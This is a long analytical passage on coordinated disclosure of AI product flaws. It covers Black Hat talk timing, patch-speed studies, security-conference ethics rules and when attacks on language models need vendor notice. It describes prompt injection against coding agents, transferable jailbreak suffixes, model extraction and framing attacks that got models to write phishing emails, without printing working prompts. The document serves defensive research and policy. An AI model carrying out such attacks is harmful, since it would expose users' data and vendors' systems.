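Even a cluster of repairs in late July would be weak evidence that talks prompt repairs, because talks are a selected sample. Black Hat asks applicants about patches, and its reviewers may prefer flaws that vendors have already fixed. Speakers also like severe flaws, which a sensible vendor would repair quickly with or without a conference. Both preferences would make talks look more effective than they are. But speakers also have reason to choose attacks that no vendor will fix, since these make better demonstrations, and that would make talks look less effective. There is no good way to tell from the programme which effect is larger.

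Three other teams also found flaws in the Anthropic tool that Novee studied, the Claude Code GitHub Action, which lets the agent work on code projects automatically. GMO Flatt Security found that one of the tool's modes did not check who was giving it work. Tenable (2026) reported another flaw on 12 February, and Microsoft (2026) published its own finding in June. A patch in July could therefore be a response to any of the four teams.

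Reports whose published accounts mention no conference talk are the closest thing to a comparison group, and their results are just as mixed. Anthropic fixed the core of a flaw within four days of GMO Flatt's report in January 2026 and added further protections through the spring, according to The Hacker News (2026). The day after Tenable reported its finding, an automated system on the platform that handles Anthropic's reports classed it as a configuration issue. Tenable had to argue that it was a real vulnerability before Anthropic fixed it.

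Flaws that affect several vendors at once make it easier to compare vendors' responses, because each vendor hears about much the same problem. The security firm AIR found that four coding agents failed to check that a plugin's code was still the version a reviewer had approved, and it told all four vendors in June 2026. In mid-September, 80 to 109 days after those reports, Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes. Microsoft had not, and Google had chosen to retire its agent without repairing it, which left existing installations exposed.

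The firm Wiz reported a flaw in six coding assistants, and ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* gives a similar account. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw. Anthropic rejected the report, saying that the user had chosen to trust the folder and approved the change.

Vendors sometimes fix flaws quickly even when no conference date is set, and they have refused to fix some despite one. Their response seems to depend more on whether they consider the behaviour a flaw than on whether there is a conference date. This judgement is based on about a dozen cases that the finders chose to publicise, and a larger sample could overturn it.

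Vendors could use records they probably already keep to settle whether talk dates speed up fixes. For each report, they would need the day it arrived, the day they learned of a publication date and the day the fix went live. They could then compare reports of the same age and severity, with and without a talk, to see which were more likely to be fixed in the 30 days before the talk. If the dates matter, the reports with a talk should be increasingly likely to be fixed, relative to the others, as the talk approaches.

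### Evidence from ordinary software

Economists have done something like this for older software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC with data from SecurityFocus, a site that published vulnerabilities. Some of the flaws became public before the vendor had a patch, while others stayed private for longer, so the economists could ask whether vendors became more likely to patch a flaw once it was public.

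They found that after disclosure, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment as before. Vendors also moved faster on severe flaws, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source companies. Vendors responded more slowly when the disclosure didn't come from CERT/CC, which suggests that it matters who publishes.

Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day. The patch will take 100 days on average, and there is about a 26% chance that it will be released within 30 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the average falls to 40 days, and the chance of a patch within 30 days rises to about 53%. Real vendors don't have a constant daily chance, but an effect of that size would matter to their users.

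The study has a comparison group, which the record of conference talks lacks, but it is not an experiment, because nobody chose at random which flaws became public. A flaw may leak early because attackers are already using it, which would also make the vendor hurry to fix it. The economists could adjust for a flaw's severity, but probably not for everything the vendor knew about the danger.

Their main result also differs in timing, because it concerns what vendors did after a flaw became public, whereas a talk date is supposed to pressure them beforehand with the threat of publication. Vendors met nearly all of Project Zero's deadlines, which is closer to that situation, but there is no comparison group. Together, these two pieces of evidence make it quite likely that a believable publication date speeds up repairs of conventional software. Neither can show how much a Black Hat slot adds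 to a deadline the researcher would have set anyway.

The result should apply best to AI products that resemble the software in the study, such as LangGraph, which LangChain issues in numbered releases that users have to install. Coding agents that run on a developer's own machine are similar.

Vendors often fix hosted services faster, so a deadline can save less time. A vendor that takes four days on average has about a 25% chance of finishing the fix on any given day. If a deadline made that chance two and a half times as high, the average would fall by just over two days, to 1.6. CodeRabbit finished its fix within hours, so a deadline could have saved almost no time.

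Some vendors, at the other extreme, call the behaviour intended. If such a vendor has only a 0.01% chance each day of changing its product, the same multiplier raises the chance of a change within 90 days from about 1% to about 2%. Publicity might still persuade the vendor to reconsider, but that would be a change of policy, not a faster planned repair. A study of patches can also treat each flaw as open or closed, which is hard to do with Meged's three rounds at Anthropic.

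A companion study, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), found that vendors patched faster when other vendors shared the same flaw, including vendors in different markets. If that holds for AI, a talk on three rival coding agents should put more pressure on each vendor than three separate talks would. The effect may be limited, since two of the four vendors AIR told about its flaw still had no fix about three months later.

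### The charge of timing findings for publicity

Most of the speakers in the table work for companies that sell security products or services, and critics say that such firms choose their dates to attract customers. The firms certainly plan for publicity. Novee had four sessions that week, on AI agents and on business software written in Java, and trade publications were previewing them by the end of July (e.g. Mitchell, 2026, *Novee to reveal AI agent & Java flaws at Black Hat*). Meged builds AI agents for automated security testing. Zenity names its attacks, such as AgentFlayer and PleaseFix, and directs readers to more material on each one in its recap of the 2026 conference.

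The motive harms people only if it leads a firm to hold back information they could have used. Once a vendor has fixed a hosted service, its customers lose little by waiting for the details, but other companies may have built the same weakness into their own products. CodeRabbit repaired its service quickly, for example, but its competitors had to wait until August 2025 to check their own code-review services. They could have done so in February if Kudelski Security had published then.

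The firms reply that publicity gets flaws fixed, and they have some good examples. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid a researcher named Guan for attacks on their coding agents and then kept quiet about the flaws. Without a public notice, customers still running an old version don't know they have a reason to update. Anthropic rejected the flaw that Wiz reported, yet it added a warning for users around the time Wiz published, and current versions of its agent handle the risky kind of file differently. Anthropic may have already planned those changes, so the timing doesn't prove that publicity caused them.

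In some cases, a private report was enough. LangChain fixed its most urgent flaw in three weeks, and Porat praises its response. GMO Flatt got a fix in four days. Publicity seems most useful when a vendor disputes the report or fixes the flaw without telling anyone, and much less useful when the vendor agrees with the finder and is already working on a fix.

Publicity did not settle the dispute between Zenity and vendors over what counts as a flaw. In 2025, some vendors told the firm that the behaviour it had found was intended. After a year of press coverage, some vendors gave the same answer in 2026 about different products. Other vendors issued fixes in both years, so the talks may have done some good.

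The firms' reply is also a stronger argument for publishing than for waiting until August to do it. AIR and Wiz both got press coverage for flaws in well-known coding agents without any mention of a Black Hat talk. A firm can also publish earlier and still give its talk. Porat put the full LangGraph analysis online 55 days before presenting it, and Black Hat still had the talk on its programme. Check Point could do that partly because LangGraph was only one of six frameworks in the talk, so much of the material was still new to the audience. A researcher with a single finding gives up more by posting it early.

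## What academic venues require authors to tell vendors

Black Hat asks speakers whether they have told the vendor but leaves the timing to the speakers. Two leading academic security conferences are stricter. USENIX Security expects authors to report a flaw when they find it, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) gives them until the rebuttal, the written reply they send reviewers before the decision. Most other security conferences set no date.

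### The change at IEEE S&P

For its 2025 symposium, the IEEE S&P committee considered telling the vendor 45 to 90 days before a paper's publication to be "consistent with authors' ethical obligations", and it linked to the policies of CERT/CC and Project Zero for the two figures. Authors had to describe in the submission what they had done or planned to do about the flaw, but they did not have to tell the vendor before submitting.

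The organisers dropped that passage a year later. "Authors are required to disclose vulnerabilities no later than the rebuttal deadline", according to IEEE S&P's *Call for Papers* for 2026. The organisers strongly recommend telling the vendor by submission. Authors who haven't done so must explain why and set out a plan in the paper. Authors who can't meet the rebuttal deadline must email the programme chairs, who will consider a longer wait only in exceptional situations. IEEE S&P kept the same wording for 2027.

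The change makes little difference to the number of days a vendor gets. In the second 2026 cycle, authors had to send their rebuttal by 17 February and their final version by 17 April, and S&P publishes final versions immediately. A vendor told on the last permitted day had about 59 days before publication, which is within the old range.

The new rule matters more for papers that S&P rejects. A disclosure window counted back from publication never starts for a rejected paper, because it has no publication date. Its authors could keep the flaw to themselves while they revised the paper and submitted it elsewhere, and S&P makes them wait a year before resubmitting there. Now authors should tell the vendor about any flaw described in a paper that reaches the rebuttal, whatever the committee decides. They also can't wait for the decision before telling the vendor, since decisions in that cycle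 came 20 days after the rebuttal was due.

S&P still can't enforce disclosure for every paper. It rejects a first batch early, on 19 January in that cycle, so their authors never write a rebuttal, and it has no power over them afterwards. Some of those papers will be wrong about the flaw, but a committee can also reject a badly written paper about a real one.

The organisers' reason for the new deadline is that S&P has no conditional acceptances, so reviewers have to decide on what they know at submission and rebuttal, and can count a failure to tell the vendor against the paper. A committee that could accept papers conditionally might accept one provided its authors told the vendor first. This explains why the deadline falls at the rebuttal, but not why the rule changed in 2026, because S&P had no conditional acceptances in 2025 either.

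### Reporting on discovery at USENIX

In its 2026 ethics guidelines, USENIX says it expects researchers "to disclose vulnerabilities as soon as they are discovered", because an attacker may find the same flaw independently and because fixes take time. The organisers allow exceptions for "strong and convincing reasons". The committee may reject a paper if its authors have not told the vendor before submitting and make no convincing ethical case for the delay.

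Authors who want to delay disclosure have to show that waiting is best for users or for people in general. That rules out some reasons they probably find persuasive, such as the fear that the vendor will patch the product before the experiments are finished or that a rival will hear of the result. A better argument might be that telling one vendor would expose the users of five other products before anyone had warned their makers.

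The two rules can set deadlines months apart. Suppose a researcher found a flaw in a hosted assistant on 1 October 2025 and submitted a paper to S&P on 13 November. USENIX would have expected a report in October, while S&P would have let the researcher wait until 17 February, 139 days after the discovery, if the paper included an explanation.

Authors have some reason to prefer the later date, since it lets them finish their experiments and reviewers may spot a mistake that would have wasted the vendor's time. But, as with a Black Hat proposal, several reviewers then learn of the flaw before the company that can fix it. USENIX's rule is clearly better for users when the flaw is in a hosted service that the vendor could repair within a day. The later date is easier to defend when the authors aren't yet sure they have found a flaw.

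USENIX also asks authors to state in the paper whom they told and what happened as a result. For a widespread flaw, the organisers suggest reporting it to a coordinator such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, instead of or as well as the individual vendors.

USENIX Security already expected immediate reporting in its 2025 guidelines, but the penalty was milder. It warned that authors who reported late might face rejection or "may receive a revision decision", which gave them a chance to correct the problem and resubmit. For 2026 the organisers abolished major revisions, and rejection is the only penalty left in that passage.

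### What the other conferences ask for

ACM CCS, the third of the four leading security conferences, doesn't set its own date for disclosure. Its 2026 *Call for Papers* requires an ethics section in any paper that raises ethical concerns, for instance through "real-world vulnerability analysis". The section must cover risks, benefits and the steps taken to limit harm, and responsible disclosure appears only as an example of such a step. For detailed guidance, the organisers say they follow the USENIX Security 2026 ethics policy, under which authors are by default expected to report flaws to vendors immediately. An author who reads only the CCS page could reasonably conclude that telling vendors is optional.

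The fourth, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), asks for a plan. Koch and colleagues quote its long-standing requirement that authors writing about a potentially high-impact vulnerability "should discuss their plan for responsible disclosure". An author can satisfy this by promising to write to the vendor later. NDSS added a reference to ethics review in 2025 and expanded its ethics section again for 2026.

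Koch and colleagues read the calls for papers of ten security and privacy conferences from 2018 to 2026, using archived copies when the originals were unavailable. Most of the calls contained no specific disclosure requirement. They could classify the 2026 calls of eight conferences, and report that the four leading conferences mention disclosure while the other four don't. IEEE Euro S&P, one of the four that don't, had asked authors to follow responsible disclosure practices from 2022 to 2025, then cut the phrase when it shortened its ethics section.

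The table sets out the rules. The rows from NDSS down rely on Koch and colleagues.

| Conference and year | What it asks about vendor notice | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Required, unless the authors justify a delay | On discovery |
| IEEE S&P 2025 | Expected, with steps taken or planned described in the paper | 45 to 90 days before publication |
| IEEE S&P 2026 and 2027 | Required | Rebuttal deadline |
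| ACM CCS 2026 | Suggested as a way to limit harm, with a reference to USENIX's policy | None of its own |
| NDSS 2025 | A plan, if the flaw may have a high impact | None |
| ACSAC 2025 | A plan, as one of several ethical points to discuss | Before publication |
| RAID 2025 | A discussion of possible steps | None |
| IEEE Euro S&P 2026 | No mention | None |
| PETS, ACM Asia CCS and ESORICS 2026 | No mention | None |

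The study is a good guide to which conferences mention disclosure, but not to how strict they are. Koch and colleagues wanted to know whether the rules cover privacy problems as well as security flaws, so they sorted the calls by subject and did not track deadlines. They describe S&P's wording as unchanged since 2021, although the organisers had made the most important recent change by replacing the 45-to-90-day window with the rebuttal deadline.

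Authors may notify vendors even when a call for papers doesn't mention it. Koch and colleagues regard vendor notice as effectively a requirement for security papers, and most of the security papers they sampled reported it. Written rules matter most for people who don't know this custom, such as first-time authors or machine-learning researchers submitting to a security conference.

### How the organisers check

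Most of these requirements are recent. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a CCS 2026 paper by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, traces their history at the four leading security conferences. It draws on 99 calls for papers and submission guidelines, 12 messages from programme chairs, 37 review forms, and interviews with 10 junior researchers and 10 senior ones who had chaired committees or tracks. USENIX Security was the first of the four to mention research ethics, in a single sentence in its 2013 call. NDSS followed in 2015, and S&P and CCS in 2017.

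University of Minnesota researchers caused a scandal by deliberately sending flawed code to the Linux kernel project without its consent, and S&P accepted their paper for 2021. The following year, S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees, small groups within the programme committee that look at papers with possible ethical problems. Nine of the 20 interviewees mentioned the Minnesota case as a reason for the growing attention to ethics, though one senior researcher thought it had only sped up a change already under way.

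Chairs of these committees described their process to Hantke and colleagues. A reviewer flags a paper on the review form. One or two committee members then read it and question the authors through the submission website, which keeps the authors anonymous. The committee makes a recommendation, and the programme chairs decide. CCS has no central ethics committee and leaves such cases to the chairs of its subject tracks.

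In a disclosure case, the committee may only need to ask whether the authors have told the vendor. If they haven't, they can still do it that week. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees saw this as an important difference from other ethical failings, because nobody can undo the mistreatment of people in an experiment. That supports S&P's choice of the rebuttal as the deadline for telling the vendor. One ethics committee chair also supported rejecting papers outright for failure to disclose, provided the call for papers had clearly stated the rule.

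The process is weakest at its first step, because the ethics committee sees a paper only if a reviewer flags it. Interviewees worried that reviewers absorbed in the technical work would miss problems, and one suggested that the committee should also check a random sample of papers.

USENIX tried to reduce that risk by making every author write about ethics. For 2026, each paper needed an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations". It had to list everyone the research might affect and the possible harms to each, and explain what the authors did to reduce those harms and why they decided to go ahead and publish. When they registered the paper, authors also had to state that they had read the ethics rules, that they believed the research and their next steps were ethical, and that the appendix complied with the guidelines. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the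 appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly named.

None of the three statements mentions the vendor. An author who has told nobody about the flaw can truthfully make all three if they believe the delay is ethical and argue for it in the appendix. Only a reviewer who reads the appendix closely can judge whether the argument is sound.

S&P relies more on its submission form. For 2027, authors fill in an ethics field when they register and, if their paper is accepted, add the same section to the final version. They can write "None", but the organisers encourage them to explain how they reached that conclusion. S&P also tells authors to leave full CVE identifiers out of the submission, because these could reveal who the authors are. Reviewers therefore have to trust much of what authors say about their dealings with the vendor.

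Rules on sharing code also complicate disclosure. USENIX required its 2026 authors to give reviewers their data and programs at submission, and made acceptance conditional on keeping that material public afterwards. For a paper about an attack, the material may include the attack itself. USENIX lets authors withhold it if criminals could use it before defences are in place, and CCS accepts responsible disclosure as a reason, but both ask for an explanation in the paper. An author who has a repair date from the vendor can explain the omission much more easily than one who has never contacted the vendor.

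### Missing sections and copied text

In the first year that ethics sections were compulsory, USENIX Security rejected over 20% of papers in its first 2025 cycle, mainly because they lacked the section, according to Hantke and colleagues. The figure presumably covers only papers rejected without a full review, since a leading conference rejects most of its submissions anyway. It doesn't measure how many authors had failed to warn a vendor.

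Hantke and colleagues write that the requirement caught many authors off guard. USENIX Security's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* had listed new ethics guidelines and an extra page for ethics among the main changes, but an extra page sounds optional, and a busy author could easily have missed that it was compulsory.

Some interviewees disliked the enforcement more than the idea. "Almost anyone I've talked to hates it", one programme chair said of the new requirement, mostly because of the desk rejections. Two junior researchers admitted copying wording from other papers or using a language model to write the section. A senior researcher compared this to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse the same password everywhere. More than half of the interviewees, however, said that ethics sections helped them think about their own work.

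Frequent changes to the rules make the box-ticking worse. Half of the interviewees complained that the guidelines change every year, even at the same conference. An author whose paper is rejected may have to rewrite the ethics section in a different format for the next venue, which takes time but may not improve the ethics. One interviewee knew of a paper that one leading conference rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted.

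USENIX Security changed its policy again for 2027. It now only recommends an ethics appendix, whereas in the previous two editions the chairs could reject a paper without review for lacking an ethics section. It still asks reviewers to evaluate the ethics of every submission, and the committee can reject papers on ethical grounds. Fewer sound papers should now be rejected for that omission, but an author who skips the appendix may never tell reviewers whether the vendor knows about the flaw.

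Hantke and colleagues had recommended nearly the opposite, that ethics sections stay compulsory with clearly defined exceptions. They suggested that authors could use a short list of questions to check whether they qualify for an exception. Several interviewees favoured a checklist like the one used by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which would make it harder to forget a required item. A checklist might also encourage authors to tick boxes without much thought, but reviewers could see which items each author had ticked.

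The interviewees rated other remedies on a five-point scale. Adding outside ethics experts to the committees and providing teaching material for particular research methods each averaged 4.6. USENIX had already paired philosophers with technical reviewers in 2025, and two interviewees said this worked well. A single ethics committee for all four conferences averaged 4.0, although programme chairs doubted they could staff it. A badge for papers with especially thorough ethics sections averaged only 2.45. These scores probably overstate support in the wider field, because the 20 interviewees had agreed to talk about ethics and the interviewers had told them to ignore practical limits.

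Hantke and colleagues propose common rules for all four conferences and a steering body to maintain those rules, and they have opened a public wiki as a start. They also propose publishing anonymised rejection decisions, so that authors could see what committees consider unacceptable.

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) tries to make the existing rules easier to follow by helping authors identify the people their work may affect, which is the starting point of USENIX's ethics analysis. In Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*, coauthor Paschal Amusuo admitted that he too had considered risks only when writing up the paper, and said the new rules push researchers to consider them at the planning stage. That would help vendors, since a team that has already decided whom to contact can send its report sooner. Amusuo and his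 coauthors also accept that strict rules could discourage valuable research if applied inflexibly.

Vendor notice is probably the easiest part of research ethics for the conferences to agree on. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees agreed that it was crucial, and one called it the area where the field has the most experience and the most potential for rules. They also wanted room for exceptions, for example when a vendor has broken an earlier embargo. A useful common rule could simply require authors to state on the submission form whom they told and when, or why they told nobody. Black Hat already asks its speakers for most of this, and such answers would be harder to copy from another paper than a page of general reflection.

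### Where attacks on models fit

USENIX and CCS both welcome papers on attacks against machine-learning systems, including prompt injection, and their ethics rules apply to those papers. Both require the papers to describe the attacker, the parts of the system under attack, and how general and practical the attack is. CCS gives the example of showing that an attack works across several model families, and it considers a mere collection of examples found by trial and error out of scope.

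An attack that works on six companies' assistants makes a stronger paper than one that works on a single company's, so authors have good reason to test more products. Each added product can mean another vendor to notify, often late in the project when the submission deadline is close. Under USENIX's rule, researchers should write to each vendor as soon as the attack works on its product, rather than waiting to notify them all at once.

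Authors can be reluctant to report a flaw if their tests broke the provider's terms of service, because the report would reveal the breach to the vendor. USENIX expects researchers who test live services, including non-public models they pay to access, to weigh the cost and disruption to the provider and its other users. In 2025, it wanted authors to justify any breach of the terms in the paper. In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX still expects authors to have weighed the risks, but lets them leave out some or all of the details. This protects authors from readers of the paper but not from the vendor, who will probably find the test traffic in its own logs.

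Many attacks on models appear at machine-learning and language conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL, which neither Koch and colleagues nor Hantke and colleagues compared. Ideas do pass between security and machine learning. For example, S&P based its rules for authors' use of generative AI on those of SaTML, an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, but those rules don't cover telling vendors. An author who moves a rejected paper from S&P to a machine-learning conference is no longer bound by S&P's rebuttal deadline, but should still keep to the original date because the product's users are just as exposed as before.

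The security conferences also leave open what counts as a vulnerability in a model. S&P's rule covers software flaws, hardware weaknesses and "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems". The rule should cover an injected instruction that makes a commercial assistant send out a user's email. It is much less clear whether it covers a prompt that gets the assistant to write something rude, or an attack tested only on a model the authors trained themselves.

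## Deciding whether an attack on a model calls for vendor notice

Conference rules on disclosure cover vulnerabilities, so a researcher who attacks a language model first has to decide whether they have found one. The result may be a flaw in a named product, such as an assistant sending a user's files to a stranger. It may be a general technique that works on many companies' models. Or it may be a new instance of a known weakness, such as a model's tendency to answer a forbidden question when the user calls it research. One paper can contain all three, so authors should judge each result separately.

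### A flaw in a named product

An attack exposes a product flaw if it lets somebody harm the product's users or vendor, and the vendor could change the product to prevent it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes a view of AI flaws that considers only the outcome. On this view, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model, so authors don't have to settle whether the model itself is broken. For example, if an assistant emails files to a stranger, its vendor can make it ask the user before sending anything, even if the model inside it is easy to mislead.

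Some of these flaws are in the ordinary software around a model. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of llama-cpp-python, a library for running language models, which had a flaw that let attackers run commands on other people's computers. The maintainers of a library like this can release a corrected version.

Authors should report a product flaw to the vendor's security team, because the vendor can probably fix or mitigate it, and users are exposed until it does. Authors who are unsure whether they have understood what they saw should still report it, because the vendor has the code and the logs and can often settle the question faster than they can.

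In some attacks, the vendor is the victim. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, published by Carlini and colleagues in 2024, describes one. According to Lent and colleagues, who cite the case as a good example of disclosure, Carlini and colleagues reported the attack to OpenAI and released the paper only after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

### A technique that works on many models

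The best-known case of notice for a general technique is from July 2023. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented an automatic way to find a string of text that makes a chatbot answer a request it would normally refuse, an attack researchers call a jailbreak. The strings could also work on models other than the ones used to find them, including closed commercial models.

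The team writes on the paper's project page that it told the companies hosting those closed models about the results before publication. The New York Times (2023) reported that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week". The paper went online on Thursday 27 July, so the companies probably had at most three or four days' notice.

With 90 days' notice, the vendors could have studied the method more closely, but they probably still would have had no complete defence by the day of publication. They could block the strings in the paper, but anyone with the method could quickly produce more. "There is no obvious solution," Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told The New York Times. Experts had spent nearly a decade failing to stop similar attacks on image-recognition systems.

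The team also thought that publishing would add little harm at first, because people were already sharing jailbreaks written by hand. It expected the risk to grow as companies built systems that acted on their own. Companies have since built such systems, so authors who publish a similar technique now have less reason to assume it will do little damage.

In conventional security, practitioners often report a specific flaw privately before they release code that exploits it. But they share general attack tools such as sqlmap, which automates a common attack on databases, without giving notice, since nobody could warn every website the tool might work on. That justification rarely holds for attacks on leading AI models, because few companies make them and researchers have usually tested each model by name.

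Notifying vendors gets harder as the number of models grows. Lent and colleagues point out that language researchers are under pressure to run experiments on ever more models, and that they can automate the experiments but not the conversations with vendors. Security researchers have faced the same problem. In the sample that Koch and colleagues studied, one team reported only some of its findings because reporting them all was too much work. Another team found flaws in many small apps on a Tencent platform, and it told Tencent instead of each developer.

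Researchers who break 40 chatbots built on four companies' models could write to those four companies rather than to every chatbot's developer. This works only if the weakness is in the model. If one of the chatbots can issue refunds, its developer needs a separate report, because the company that made the model may not know about the refunds and can't switch them off.

Vendors may also ignore a report about a technique. Boucher and colleagues told the makers of several commercial language systems that a single invisible character could disrupt the systems. Piao and colleagues write that Boucher's team got little response and that most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

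### A new instance of a known weakness

Owiredu-Ashley (2026) did not notify any vendor of the attacks in *ADVERSA*. He trained a model to attack three others, made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in conversations of up to ten turns. One of its five goals was to obtain a phishing email that appeared to come from a bank. The attacker succeeded in four of 15 conversations, three times on the first turn, by presenting the request as something legitimate, such as graduate research or a network test.

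Owiredu-Ashley says he found "no novel technical vulnerability". Other researchers had already described these ways of framing a request, and none was specific to one company's model. He also acknowledges that his evidence was thin. He ran one conversation for each pairing of model and goal, so he couldn't tell a vendor how often an attack would work. Vendors have limited time for reports, and another variation on a known attack may distract them from a more serious flaw.

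A vendor can know that academic framing sometimes works without knowing that a particular wording gets a complete answer from its current model on the first attempt. Owiredu-Ashley kept the successful prompts out of the paper because the exact wording could help attackers, but offered to share them with researchers who asked. Wording worth withholding from attackers is probably also useful to the vendor. He could have sent two prompts to Anthropic and one each to Google and OpenAI with almost no effort.

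When a weakness is already known, authors can ask whether they are holding anything back from the paper. If they have only measured how well published prompts work, they can tell the vendor little that it couldn't read for itself. If they are withholding an attack because it is dangerous, they should send it to the vendor whose model it works on.

### Open-weight models

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. They can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so a 90-day wait protects fewer people than it would for a hosted service. The wait still gives the developer time to improve the next version or put a warning on the model's download page, and it gives companies that run the model for customers time to add a filter. These companies may have had no part in making the model, so authors who notify only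 the developer may miss the people best placed to act.

Lent and colleagues recommend making a reasonable effort to reach the model's provider. For a smaller developer, they suggest emailing the model paper's authors or opening an issue (a public comment thread) on the platform that hosts the model, such as GitHub or Hugging Face. Including the attack in an issue makes the attack public immediately, so it is safer to use the issue only to ask for a private contact.

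What authors should do is less clear when nobody maintains the model, and Lent and colleagues leave the question open. Many of the papers they studied describe attacks on BERT and RoBERTa, older models from Google and Meta that are still widely used. Neither company is likely to retrain its model because of a new paper. Authors who know of a service that depends on such a model, especially in a field such as healthcare, should warn the service's operator, who may be able to switch models.

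### Published academic defences

Many attack papers don't target a product. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke 13 defences that other researchers had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. The defences were meant to protect models against adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies them.

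Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all 13 defences and offered to share the attack code or examples of the altered inputs. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

This kind of notice is mainly a check on accuracy. An attack can appear to succeed because the attackers implemented the defence incorrectly, and the people who designed the defence are the most likely to notice. Secrecy matters much less than it would for a product. The 13 teams whose defences Tramèr and colleagues attacked had all claimed that their defences would hold against an attacker who knew exactly how the model worked, so a public attack only tests that claim. Tramèr and colleagues released the code for every attack.

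Researchers who get early notice of an attack on their defence could use the time to argue or to publish a revised version first, but a deadline of two or three weeks limits that risk. If a company has built the defence into a product, its users may be exposed, so whoever found the attack should treat it as a product flaw and tell the company too.

### What authors say they did

Zou and Tramèr may be exceptions. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published from 2019 to 2024. They read the sections where authors usually discuss ethics, then searched the text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". They found no paper whose authors clearly stated that they had told a vendor before publishing. Forty-one of the 80 papers did not discuss ethics at all.

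Lent and colleagues think the choice of models partly explains why authors didn't mention notifying vendors. Some had trained a simple model themselves, which left nobody to notify, and many used BERT or RoBERTa. But authors who attacked newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, didn't mention notice either. Lent and colleagues advise authors to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and to say so in the paper.

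The absence of any report of notice in 80 papers is unlikely to be due to chance. If one paper in 20 reported notice, a random sample of 80 would include none of them less than 2% of the time. The sample was not random, but it was fairly large for the field. Lent and colleagues estimate that it covers at least 35% of the relevant papers at the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

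Researchers report notice much more often in general security papers. Koch and colleagues found that the researchers had told everyone affected in 16 of 23 such papers, and some of those affected in one. The other six teams reported no notice, but two of them gave a reason. One found that the developers had already fixed every flaw in the latest version of their software, and the other couldn't identify the people responsible because they were anonymous users of a blockchain.

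Privacy researchers behave more like the authors in Lent's sample. Koch and colleagues looked at 19 papers on privacy violations. The researchers had told everyone responsible in four cases and only some of those responsible in three, and the other 12 papers did not mention notification. Koch and colleagues reasonably suggest that security researchers differ because they assume somebody will exploit an open flaw, whereas a company can break a privacy law without harming anyone.

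Attacks on models can also be sorted by whether they harm anyone other than the user. A user who gets a chatbot to insult them harms nobody else. But getting it to reveal another person's medical history harms that person, so authors should treat that attack as a security flaw even if the prompts look much the same.

The gap between 16 of 23 and none of 80 exaggerates the difference between the two fields. Koch and colleagues included only papers whose authors had looked for vulnerabilities, while Lent and colleagues also included papers about defences. A fairer comparison would cover only attacks on products in use at the time.

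Both teams could count only the vendor notice that authors reported in their papers. Some authors may have told a vendor but left it out for lack of space, or because the vendor asked them to. Koch and colleagues think unreported notice is unlikely to have affected their results much, since some privacy authors did report giving notice. The counts also can't show whether a vendor received a useful report or learned of the attack the day before publication. Lent and colleagues excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed, including the preprint by Zou and colleagues, who did tell the vendors.

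### When the vendor excludes the flaw

Some vendors have no way to receive a report, and others say in advance that they don't want certain kinds of reports. Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They found no public reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

These companies usually accepted flaws that break a familiar security rule, such as those that let one customer read another's data. They were much less consistent about flaws in what a model writes. The table shows how often their policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of flaw. Model extraction means copying all or part of a model through its public interface, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

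| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Only 11 of the 264 companies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted them, so most authors can't learn from a vendor's policy whether the vendor wants jailbreak reports. The policies also change often. At least 20 companies changed what their policies say about AI in 2024, and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025, when the study's record of changes ends.

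Companies gave several reasons for excluding a flaw. Eight said researchers hadn't shown a real effect on security, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five cited results that nobody could reproduce reliably. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible.

If a vendor has excluded jailbreaks, authors can reasonably ask why they should report one. The vendor will probably close the report without changing anything, after its staff have spent time on something they had asked people not to send. It may also suspend the account the authors used for testing.

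But an exclusion often means only that the vendor won't pay for the report. Piao and colleagues found companies that offered no reward for AI flaws but still took reports through a separate channel, and others that made exceptions when a researcher could demonstrate harm. A vendor can also use a report without accepting that its product has a flaw. It can block the attack's exact wording, search its logs for earlier attempts and decide what to tell customers. Anthropic, for example, rejected Wiz's report but added a warning for users.

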